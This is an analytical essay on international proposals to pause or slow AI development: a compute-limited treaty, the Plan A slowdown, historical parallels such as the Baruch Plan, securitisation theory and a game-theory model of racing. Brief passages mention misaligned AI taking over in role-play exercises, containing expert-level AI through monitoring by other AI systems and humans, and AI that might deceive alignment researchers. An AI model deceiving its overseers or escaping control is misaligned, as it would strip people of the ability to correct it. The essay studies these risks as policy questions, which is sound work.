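Scher and colleagues want a worldwide treaty because they think a narrower halt would soon fail. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but other countries carried on, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty would therefore be open to every country, but the United States and China would run it as the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Each could also veto the decisions of the technical body that manages daily work.

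The treaty's main limits apply to things inspectors can count, including the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model and the number of AI chips in one place. The draft measures the chips against Nvidia's H100, which companies widely use to train AI.

| What inspectors count | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train a new model | Above 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Operations for further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ | Ban |
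| Operations in any training run below those limits | Above 10²² | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| Operations in smaller training runs | Below 10²² | No oversight |
| Chips in one cluster | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Only at declared sites, under monitoring |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would own enough chips to come under the rules. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

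Countries would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them to declared sites. Inspectors would then count the chips and check what they were being used for, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. The technical body could make exceptions for projects such as medical tools and self-driving cars.

The treaty would also ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI and into more powerful AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people, but not of the millions who, by Scher and colleagues'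 estimate, have a basic technical knowledge of AI.

The treaty has no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other members could still act against it, by force as a last resort.

Scher and colleagues expect that a halt would need to last decades, mainly because they think alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, is hard and its solutions would be difficult to check. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short. Some AI companies hope to save time by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that the first systems able to do this work might themselves be misaligned, and that weaker ones might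 not solve the problem. Even if alignment proved easy, governments would want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and concentration of power. Designing a treaty to last decades rather than five years would reduce the risk that it expired before anyone was ready, and it could still end early.

This is a reason to prepare for a long halt, but it doesn't show that one is possible, and Scher and colleagues admit that it may not be. They believe their rules would have worked technically if governments had adopted them in 2025, but warn that AI progress could make them less effective.

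### Why a compute ceiling weakens

Because of algorithmic progress, a fixed ceiling lets through more and more capable models. Suppose a capability takes *C* operations with today's methods, the ceiling is *L*, and methods improve by a factor of *g* each year. The capability will fit under the ceiling after

*t* = ln(*C*/*L*) / ln(*g*) years.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that methods improve threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold. It combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability, so that even models with no tests in common can be compared.

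A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today is 100 times above the treaty's ceiling. If progress reduced the operations needed sixfold each year, the capability would fit under the ceiling in about 2.6 years. If a research ban slowed that reduction to 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 11 years. The table also shows results for a capability that needs 10²⁸ operations today.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Time until a 10²⁶ capability fits under 10²⁴ | Time until a 10²⁸ capability fits under 10²⁴ |
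|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2 years | 4 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.5-fold | 11 years | 23 years |
| 1.1-fold | 48 years | 97 years |

Companies already run models that took around 10²⁶ operations to train, so the middle column shows roughly how long the ceiling would keep new models behind the best existing ones. The times in the table do not predict when disaster would strike, because superintelligence might need far more than 10²⁶ operations, and nobody knows how many.

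The research ban matters more than the exact height of the ceiling. Making the ceiling ten times stricter would add only about 1.3 years if methods improve sixfold a year, but nearly six years if they improve 1.5-fold. The 1.5-fold figure is an assumption, since no government has tried to ban this kind of research. A ban would have to remove more than three quarters of the present sixfold pace, measured in doublings per year, to reach it. A ban that only halved the pace would keep a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train above the ceiling for about five years. To keep it there for 30 years, a ban would have to limit improvement in methods to about 17% a year.

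The draft allows the technical body to keep lowering the ceiling, but the number of chips that people could own without monitoring would have to fall at the same rate. If progress were threefold a year, the limit of 16 chips would drop below a single chip within three years. At sixfold, it would do so within two. Inspectors might eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong, so they consider a research ban necessary even though they generally dislike such bans.

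The calculation assumes steady progress, but progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven. A discovery of that size would equal about two years of progress at a threefold annual rate. However, strict limits on computation would probably slow the improvement of methods even without a research ban, because researchers need many chips to test new methods.

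A ceiling on the size of training runs may not stop most AI progress. The online post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that perhaps 60% to 80% of progress comes from better methods, and the rest from larger training runs and more data.

The pace of progress can also change for years at a time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on a broad index of AI ability rose almost twice as fast after about April 2024 as in the two years before. The index reflects larger training runs as well as better methods, so it does not show that methods improved twice as fast. But if methods improved faster during a halt, the ceiling would weaken sooner than past rates suggest.

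### Plan A and its ten-year slowdown

*AI 2027*, by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes a race to superintelligence that ends in disaster. The group's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes what its members would like governments to do instead. In that scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

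Plan A is mostly a slowdown with two pauses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write the plan, explained the sequence in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while the two countries set up inspections. It then resumes at a controlled pace, with several companies in several countries working at a similar level and publishing how they train their models. Development stops again in the 2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and stays paused until researchers have solved alignment with the help of these systems.

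This is close to the order that Bostrom favours, and it raises the same question of whether people could control AI that capable. According to the plan, they could control such AI, though not a superintelligence, by keeping it in secure data centres and having other AI systems and humans monitor it.

People would give up much less under Plan A than under a full halt. In the scenario, AI roughly doubles economic output each year, and by 2036 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Governments support everyone else with a share of the proceeds. These forecasts are extreme, but even much slower growth would make the policy easier to sustain than a halt that left people without better AI for decades.

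Plan A also lets countries keep building data centres. Kokotajlo estimates that if the agreement broke down, a renewed race could begin with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the race the agreement had stopped. The plan would therefore let each country destroy the data centres its rival had built since the deal.

### Why Scott Alexander would not wait longer

Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, gives four reasons in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) for finishing within a decade or two.

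He mainly worries that the agreement would collapse. He points out that the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Such agreements can fail, but START shows that rivals can keep one going much longer than Plan A requires.

Even a small yearly chance of collapse adds up over a long halt. A deal with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would have a 74% chance of lasting ten years, a 40% chance of lasting 30 and a 22% chance of lasting 50. For a deal to have an even chance of lasting 30 years, the yearly risk could be no more than about 2.3%. That risk might fall as inspectors gained experience and the rules became routine, or rise as people grew tired of the rules.

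Role-playing exercises run by the AI Futures Project, in which participants act as governments, companies and AI systems, have shown one way a deal could end. About ten exercises began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. In roughly two of them, according to Kokotajlo, governments cut the computing power available for AI so heavily that alignment research made little progress. After a few years a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI later took over. The players invented these events, which are therefore weak evidence of how likely such an outcome is. But a ten-year agreement would have to last through two or three American presidential elections, and a 30-year one through seven or eight.

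Alexander's second reason is that some chips would remain hidden. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. Alexander reports that a government secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to develop AI powerful enough to give it a decisive advantage. Under Plan A, the monitored companies could keep advancing and stay ahead of a secret program, whereas a full halt would give the program longer to overtake them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post thinks the danger is smaller, because governments frightened enough to accept a halt would also be afraid to run a secret program, and because AI chips tend to wear out after about five years.

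Third, chips and training methods would continue to improve until a university's computers could train dangerous AI. Alexander thinks governments could slow this without much sacrifice, but stopping it completely might require authoritarian controls or slower economic growth. He expects the problem to become pressing in a few decades. The compute calculation suggests it could come sooner unless governments also restrained research.

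His last reason is that the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers would accumulate while people waited for AI that could help prevent them. He thinks this reason alone would justify a delay of decades but not centuries, somewhat longer than the others would. That estimate roughly matches the calculations in the previous section.

### When each plan would end

| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
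|---|---|---|
| Where AI capabilities stop | Before AI can automate AI research | At about the level of the best human experts |
| Expected length | Possibly decades | About ten years |
| Evidence needed to continue | A years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work | Strong confidence that expert-level AI is aligned, then a method that works for superintelligence |
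| Other conditions | Controls on misuse and the spread of AI, and a cautious project under global monitoring | Trust among governments that the resulting AI will not serve one country against the others |
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | Each government for its own companies, under pressure from the others |

Plan A's ten years are a forecast, and the second pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, according to the 80,000 Hours summary. The AI Futures Project expects vast numbers of expert-level AI systems to solve alignment quickly. If they failed, governments would have to maintain a long halt with far more capable AI already in use and many more chips in the world.

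The plans also have different defaults when governments disagree. Under the treaty, restrictions stay in place until both the United States and China agree to relax them, so either country could prolong the halt by refusing. Under Plan A, companies may continue unless regulators stop them, and a government that objects to another country's work must persuade or threaten that country. The halt is therefore more likely to last too long under the treaty, while dangerous AI development is more likely to go ahead under Plan A. Kokotajlo thinks that if Plan A fails, it will most likely be because regulators approve an AI system they wrongly believe is safe, probably in the early years.

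Neither plan explains exactly how anyone would know that alignment had been solved. The treaty's condition may be especially hard to meet, because researchers would have to show that their methods work on superintelligence while studying only much weaker systems. Plan A gives researchers stronger systems to study, but some of the evidence would come from AI that might have reasons to deceive them.

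### Objections to a full halt

Kokotajlo objects to a full halt mainly because he thinks it would probably collapse, and AI development would then return to full speed. He also thinks a halt would sacrifice most of the benefits of AI, many of which could come from systems weak enough for people to control. But he told 80,000 Hours that he might prefer a halt if he became convinced that countries could make stable agreements lasting decades. His disagreement with Scher and colleagues is therefore partly about politics, on which he admits that nobody has reliable knowledge.

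Some supporters of a halt would guard against its collapse by dismantling the AI chip industry. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post suggests destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. If the agreement failed, countries might need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would give them time to negotiate a new one. The commenter would accept a halt of a hundred years, hoping that by then the great powers would be as friendly as France and Germany are now. Kokotajlo replied that the idea might be as good as Plan A or better, though a secret project would matter more in a world with few other chips.

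Scher and colleagues considered but rejected a similar measure because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Destroying the chips would make a broken pause less dangerous, but would also make the pause more expensive and perhaps harder to start. It would take away the chatbots and other tools that Yudkowsky and Soares say people could keep.

### Objections to Plan A

Other critics think Plan A would not slow AI enough. One commenter on the launch post argued that researchers could discover and publish a much more efficient training method, and that limits on large data centres would then offer little protection. The commenter wanted criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. Kokotajlo replied that Plan A already tries to slow the improvement of methods, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, but he was open to stricter rules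 with enough political support.

The researcher Tom Davidson suggests restricting new data centres while letting training methods improve. If an agreement to do this collapsed, countries would need time to build more computing power, so progress would not speed up as suddenly. A commenter who worked on Plan A thinks a version of this policy could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's idea reasonable, but notes that nobody can uninvent a training method the way governments can switch off or destroy a data centre.

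*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one scene, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the method but Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain and shout until they agree. The paper doubts that either country would let its rival destroy much of its economy without first agreeing on rules for such disputes. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. Kokotajlo replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than an uncontrolled race, and invited others to propose a better one.

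The same critic worries that inspectors with physical access to data centres could read almost everything people did with AI. Plan A includes some privacy protections, but the critic thinks governments could easily drop them. Kokotajlo accepts that they might, though he believes surveillance would be more dangerous in an unregulated race. The draft treaty also requires chips to be monitored, so it would need similar safeguards.

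China might not want the deal. The AI Futures Project assumes that China would accept because it was falling behind, but one critic estimates the American lead at only about eight months and points to China's advantages in electricity, robots and manufacturing. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that American leaders might also find Plan A unacceptable, because it would attract China by giving Chinese companies access to American methods and time to catch up. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, China might see the agreement as an attempt to contain it.

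Kokotajlo and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. They still think governments should consider it, because opinion could shift quickly in a crisis. Kokotajlo says people in Washington are good at judging what is politically possible now, but not what will be possible after AI has changed the world for several more years.

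## Political theory of existential threats, and alarms that failed

Kokotajlo thinks a crisis could change what is politically possible, and MIRI hopes the danger from AI will become clear soon enough for governments to act. Both rely on fear to make people accept measures they would refuse today. Political scientists call this process *securitisation*, in which a speaker presents something as a threat to survival and an audience accepts exceptional measures against it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its best-known form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

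### How a danger becomes a matter of survival

Researchers who study a case of securitisation ask who is speaking, what the speaker says is in danger, which audience has to agree, and what measures follow. President George W. Bush told Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction that threatened their country. Most believed him, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, but inspectors later found no stockpiles of these weapons. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, cites the episode as evidence that people can believe in a threat that does not match the facts.

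People can also decline to treat a real danger as an emergency. Air pollution kills millions of people a year, far more than terrorism does. Yet governments have fought terrorism with mass surveillance and detention without trial, while mostly handling air pollution through ordinary regulation.

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver compares calling something a security problem to making a promise or a bet, because the words themselves change the situation. An official who uses them claims a right to do whatever is necessary to stop the threat. Wæver thinks this works only for people who already hold authority. He treats invasion as the classic example of a danger that suits this language, because a conquered state can no longer decide other political questions, such as its taxes or schools. Human extinction would suit it even better, but officials would first have to believe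 that extinction was coming.

An audience can give moral support, a formal mandate, or both. Tony Blair failed to win over British public opinion on Iraq, but Parliament voted for the war, and that was enough. Leaders might also begin a pause on AI with only a formal mandate. Sustaining it for decades without public support would be much harder, because voters could elect a government that promised to end it.

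The theory is better at describing these episodes than at predicting them. Researchers have not agreed on how much audience acceptance is enough, or how to measure it. Some treat a policy change as evidence that the audience accepted the claim of a threat, but then acceptance cannot also explain the change.

Alarming language can also lead to quite different policies. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares how the United States, the European Union and China discuss AI. All three describe its dangers in similar terms, but each has adapted its response to its own institutions, and their rules have diverged. A politician who calls AI an existential threat may therefore want a policy very different from a pause.

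### Why nobody speaks for humanity

Humanity has no government that can declare an emergency on its behalf, as a nation does. Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009) discusses how hard it is to find an audience for claims about the security of the whole world. *Macrosecuritisation* is their term for securitisation on behalf of something larger than a state, such as a civilisation or all of humankind.

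The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears used this idea to explain why states repeatedly fail to act on threats to everyone. In his 2023 doctoral dissertation, he argued that the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree or compete, because no world body has the authority to speak for humankind or the power to protect it. The leaders of the great powers can describe the same technology in two ways.

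| | Humanity's security | National security |
|---|---|---|
| Who must survive | Everyone | The nation |
| What threatens them | The technology | A rival that gets the technology first |
| Likely response | Shared limits | A race to stay ahead |

Sears argued that three things influence which description wins: the stability of the balance of power, the influence of domestic groups such as scientists, generals and companies, and leaders' personal beliefs about the danger. The balance of power matters because a state that fears falling behind is less willing to accept limits. In his account, macrosecuritisation fails when leaders fear each other more than the threat they share. His three main cases were atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014.

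Sears did not think failure was inevitable, and counted the protection of the ozone layer and the ban on biological weapons as at least partial successes. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, however, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) examine nuclear weapons and climate change and find that every attempt to macrosecuritise either one has failed. They look for the reason in how people think about time. To accept the warning, leaders must believe that human history could end, but they tend to treat the danger as a permanent part of life.

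Sears's argument is partly circular. He defined failure as a response too weak to remove the danger, and a state preoccupied with rivalry will nearly always respond weakly to a shared threat. The histories are more useful when they show what leaders believed at the time and which other choices they considered.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, doubts that the two kinds of security can be kept apart. He argues that states will protect humanity only if they come to see this as part of their national interest. They ought to find that easy with nuclear weapons, since a large nuclear war would destroy the states that fought it. Lewis-Jones thinks they find it hard because nuclear weapons have become part of how these states see themselves. A simpler explanation is that the weapons deter attack even if nobody fires them.

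MIRI argues for a halt in the way Lewis-Jones recommends. It expects superintelligence to destroy leaders' own countries along with the rest of humanity, so it does not ask them to put humanity ahead of their country. This appeal is more promising than one to pure altruism, but governments have understood the shared danger of nuclear weapons for eighty years and still tolerate it.

### The Baruch Plan

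Scientists began warning about a nuclear arms race before anyone had built a bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his concerns to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to President Franklin Roosevelt that August. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, later warned Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, that an uncontrolled race would probably bring a "disaster of civilization". In August 1945, American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By the end of December, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a United Nations commission on the control of atomic energy.

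In 1946, governments were discussing ideas that would have sounded absurd a year earlier. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied this period for lessons about AI. They identify two conditions that help radical proposals become official policy, both of which were present in 1946: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world affairs (passage reprinted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*).

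That March, a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a detailed plan. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, was its main author. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the same laboratory, the plan proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and control all uranium and thorium mining, oversee nuclear research and production, look for secret weapons programmes and license peaceful uses. The authority would also do advanced research of its own, because inspectors who fell behind the science might not recognise a new danger.

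The plan depended on controlling uranium ore. Experts thought the ore was rare, and nobody could make a bomb without it, however much they knew. By the 1950s, uranium had turned out to be more abundant than the experts had believed, so controlling every mine was no longer practical. Scher and colleagues rely on AI chips much as the plan relied on uranium, and algorithmic progress could weaken limits on chips in a similar way.

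Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American proposal. Baruch made it much stricter. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would start destroying its own bombs only after the system was in place.

On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." He warned that failure would leave everyone a slave to fear (Williams 2005). In the terms of securitisation theory, an official with authority had described a threat to all of humanity and proposed an exceptional measure to prevent it, and his most important audience was Joseph Stalin's government.

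A few days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and set up international controls afterwards. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to admit foreign inspectors and give up building a bomb while the United States still had some. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would disarm without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly working on a bomb. It was, with the help of information its spies had taken from Los Alamos.

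According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American government had given up whatever hope it had of agreement by the middle of 1946, and the serious negotiations failed by the end of the year. The online post *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts that diplomats kept talking until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and that the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The world's nuclear stockpile then grew to more than 50,000 weapons, most of them built by the two superpowers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear materials but does not own the world's supply.

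The plan may not have been a sincere test of whether a plain warning about survival can make rivals cooperate. Oppenheimer called it "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". The Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis told Summerscales that people generally understood the Soviets would reject inspections and penalties they could not veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and American and Soviet interests clashed around the world.

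The episode therefore shows more about how governments use the language of survival than about what they do when they truly believe survival is at stake. Truman's government described a choice between peace and destruction while refusing to give up its weapons first. Some supporters of international control were sincere, while others saw it as a way to gain an advantage or blame the other side for failure. A leader who warned about superintelligence in 2026 might have similarly mixed motives.

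Zaidi and Dafoe also list many differences between nuclear weapons in 1946 and AI, several of which make AI harder to control. Governments owned the early nuclear industry, whereas private companies lead AI development and people already use AI throughout the economy. Hiroshima had shown what an atomic bomb could do, but the danger of an AI accident is more theoretical. Nuclear facilities are also easier to detect and inspect. Other differences favour an agreement on AI. The great powers now know more about each other than they did in 1946, and they are not divided between two completely opposed economic systems.

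The Baruch Plan's failure did not rule out later agreements. In the early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaties limiting strategic nuclear weapons. Satellites and seismic instruments had made it easier to monitor a rival without sending inspectors onto its territory. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* came out soon after the treaties, its foreword expressed the hope that the reasons for the plan's failure would help negotiators prepare for the next round of talks. But these treaties limited arsenals that both countries already had, whereas a pause on AI, like the Baruch Plan, would have to take effect before both sides had the technology it restricts.

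### When fear starts a race

Fear for survival had also produced the bomb. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Britain and then the United States started large programmes, partly because they could not risk letting Hitler build one first. Germany's programme never progressed far. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had strong evidence of this, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because the original reason for the work had gone, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

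The people who began the Manhattan Project believed that survival was at stake and made great sacrifices because of it, as the argument for a pause predicts. But they concluded that they should build the atomic bomb as fast as possible. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union sped up its own programme, and Britain restarted the one it had merged into the American project.

A speech that raised fear of a foreign rival's AI could make a pause less likely. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 25 statements by government agencies, technical organisations and the media, found that some present AI as a danger to all of humanity and others as a matter of national security. Some name specific adversaries and justify extraordinary measures, while others discuss AI as a risk that ordinary regulation can manage.

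In *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay series, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must build superintelligence before China does, and that a comfortable lead would give it time to work on safety. He considered a treaty fanciful because he thought leaders who took AI seriously enough to fear an accident would also realise that economic and military supremacy was at stake, and would be terrified of falling even a few months behind.

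Yudkowsky and Soares think leaders who understood the threat would want to stop, while Aschenbrenner thinks leaders who understood the technology would want to win. They disagree mainly about what would happen to the winner. The country that built the first atomic bomb benefited from it, at least for a few years. If leaders thought superintelligence was dangerous but not certain to destroy them, and expected their rival to go ahead anyway, racing might seem safer than waiting. A warning could therefore frighten governments without making them stop.

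### Climate change and the comparison with war

Climate change has produced the largest number of official emergency declarations. The British Parliament declared one in May 2019, and more than 2,000 national and local governments have done the same. Most of these declarations required very little. Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019, and the next day the government approved the expansion of a major oil pipeline. In 2024, the world emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 2019.

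Some campaigners and researchers have proposed cutting emissions the way countries mobilised for the Second World War, when governments converted whole industries within a few years. Laurence Delina and Mark Diesendorf examined the idea in a 2013 paper, *Is wartime mobilisation a suitable policy model for rapid national climate mitigation?* They imagined a sudden climate disaster persuading governments to act, and looked at how several countries reorganised their economies in the 1940s. They found useful precedents for raising money and moving workers into new jobs. But wartime governments had often bypassed democratic processes, which Delina and Diesendorf considered a severe limitation of the model.

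*Torn between war and peace* (2017), by Johannes Kester and Benjamin Sovacool, argues that calls to war can do harm even when the goal is peaceful. Wæver had raised similar concerns in the 1990s about treating environmental damage as a security problem. He acknowledged that few words mobilise a society as well as "security" does. But security thinking grew out of conflicts between states, and pollution has no hostile intent behind it. People who think in terms of enemies tend to look abroad and overlook the damage they are doing themselves. Wæver also cited the political scientist Richard Moss's warning that governments might respond with centralised control, which often suits environmental problems badly. Like Buzan and others, Wæver was inclined to treat the environment as part of economic policy, for example by making producers pay for the damage they cause.

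Some of these objections apply to AI. An American who thinks of superintelligence as a threat from China may pay less attention to companies in California. But central control suits AI better than carbon emissions, because only a few companies can train the most advanced models. A superintelligence might also have its own goals, which would make it more like an enemy than climate change is.

Supporters of a pause can reasonably argue that climate change does not prove humanity will ignore a threat to its survival. Climate damage builds up over decades and differs from place to place, and few scientists expect it to kill everyone. Reducing emissions also means changing how billions of people travel, eat and heat their homes. A pause on AI would require far less change from most people, and the disaster it is meant to prevent could happen within days. Societies that respond weakly to slow,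 scattered harm might still respond strongly to sudden danger, as the members of wartime coalitions did.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, a catastrophe can be sudden even if the danger approaches gradually. Each new AI model might be only somewhat more capable than the last, so people could get used to the danger as they have to rising temperatures, and there might be no equivalent of an invasion until it was too late to respond. Second, rivalry between the great powers was enough to defeat the Baruch Plan, even though the danger was sudden and visible and a few governments could have removed it without asking most people to change how they lived.

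### How emergency powers end, or fail to end

If governments accepted a pause as an emergency measure, someone would have to decide what the emergency required and when it was over. Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that appeals to humanity's survival can concentrate power in whoever makes those decisions. Humanity cannot speak for itself, so powerful states would speak for it and might present their own interests as everyone's. Empires have used the language of humanity and civilisation to justify violence.

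Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is specific and close, like an approaching army, and it ends when the army withdraws. A risk is a possible future harm, and there is always another to guard against, so emergency powers against risks could spread without any natural limit. They cite Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as an example of where this reasoning can lead. The paper considers surveilling the entire population to stop small groups from using catastrophic technologies.

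Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has some of the features that worry Hobson and Corry. It would guard against a risk rather than a visible enemy, and it would give two governments an open-ended veto over relaxing the rules. But most of its restrictions would fall on relatively few people. Without a treaty, a handful of companies would make decisions that affect all of humanity, and they have no better claim to speak for it than the two governments do.

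The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew in jumps during wars and depressions and afterwards shrank only part of the way back. Emergency powers outlived the emergencies because officials wanted to keep them, courts accepted them as precedents, and the public came to see them as normal. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce during the First World War, and Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close the country's banks during a financial panic. Governments also grow for other reasons, since voters in richer and older societies tend to want more public services.

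Higgs meant the ratchet as a warning, and critics such as Barnett have similar fears about a pause, but the same effect could also help a pause last. If agencies, inspectors and courts made the restrictions routine, those restrictions might survive after public fear faded, without people having to sustain wartime resolve for thirty years.

Yet an established system of control can collapse quickly. For decades, communist governments in Eastern Europe suppressed opposition by calling it a threat to the state. Wæver argues that this stopped working in 1989 because the elites had lost confidence, and nobody in the leadership was willing to call for order. A pause could end the same way if the officials who enforced it no longer believed in the danger, even if every law and agency remained in place.

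In a 2004 article, *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to make emergency powers end sooner. A government could act alone for a week or two after a terrorist attack, and a simple majority of the legislature could then extend its powers for about two months. The next extension would need 60% of the vote, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%, so just over 20% of legislators could eventually end the emergency. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a simple majority and later ones need 60%. The United States has no such rule, and its presidents have renewed the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since.

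A long pause could hardly survive under Ackerman's rules. Ten years would require about 60 votes, and all but the first three would need an 80% majority, so 21 of the 100 US senators could end it. Ackerman designed the system for powers such as detaining suspects without trial, which he wanted governments to give up quickly. Supporters of a pause would do better to make it ordinary law. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate only once, and then remains in force until a country withdraws. But a president can withdraw without the Senate's approval. In 2002, without a Senate vote, George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had signed with the Soviet Union thirty years earlier.

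## Game theory and laboratory experiments on averting a shared loss

Because governments can withdraw from treaties, a pause would last only while each of the leading AI powers preferred it to a race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when they would prefer it. Researchers have also run experiments on the related question of how much members of a group will pay to avert a loss they would all share.

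### A model of two states

Many critics think that rival states would face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if both paused, but each would do better by racing whatever the other did, so both would race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues argue that states face this dilemma only if their governments think losing control of superintelligence would be a fairly mild loss. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but their argument is algebraic and readers can check it.

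In their model, two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. Racing is faster, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so if it still reaches superintelligence first, it wins safely. A safe win gives the winner 1 point and the loser 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing when *W* = 1 and shares fully in the benefits when *W* = 0. If either state loses control, both lose *C* points.

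Suppose the two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything (*W* = 1). If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82% under the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty. The table shows the average payoff to a state for three values of *C*.

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
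|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does. In the middle row, each state does best by copying the other, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. In the bottom row, pausing is slightly better even against a rival that races.

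The first change happens at a *C* of about 1.6 and the second at about 8.9. In general, a state whose rival is pausing should also pause if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1,

where *P* is its chance of winning when both make the same choice, *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85 here), and *B* measures how much speed a state gains by racing (1.5 here). A moratorium therefore serves a state's interests once the expected loss from uncontrolled AI outweighs what the state would gain from better odds of winning.

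If the loser kept 30% of the benefits, the first threshold would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. A leading state with an 80% chance of winning an even contest gains so little by racing that it should match a rival's pause at almost any positive *C*. The trailing state should match a pause only if *C* is above 3.1.

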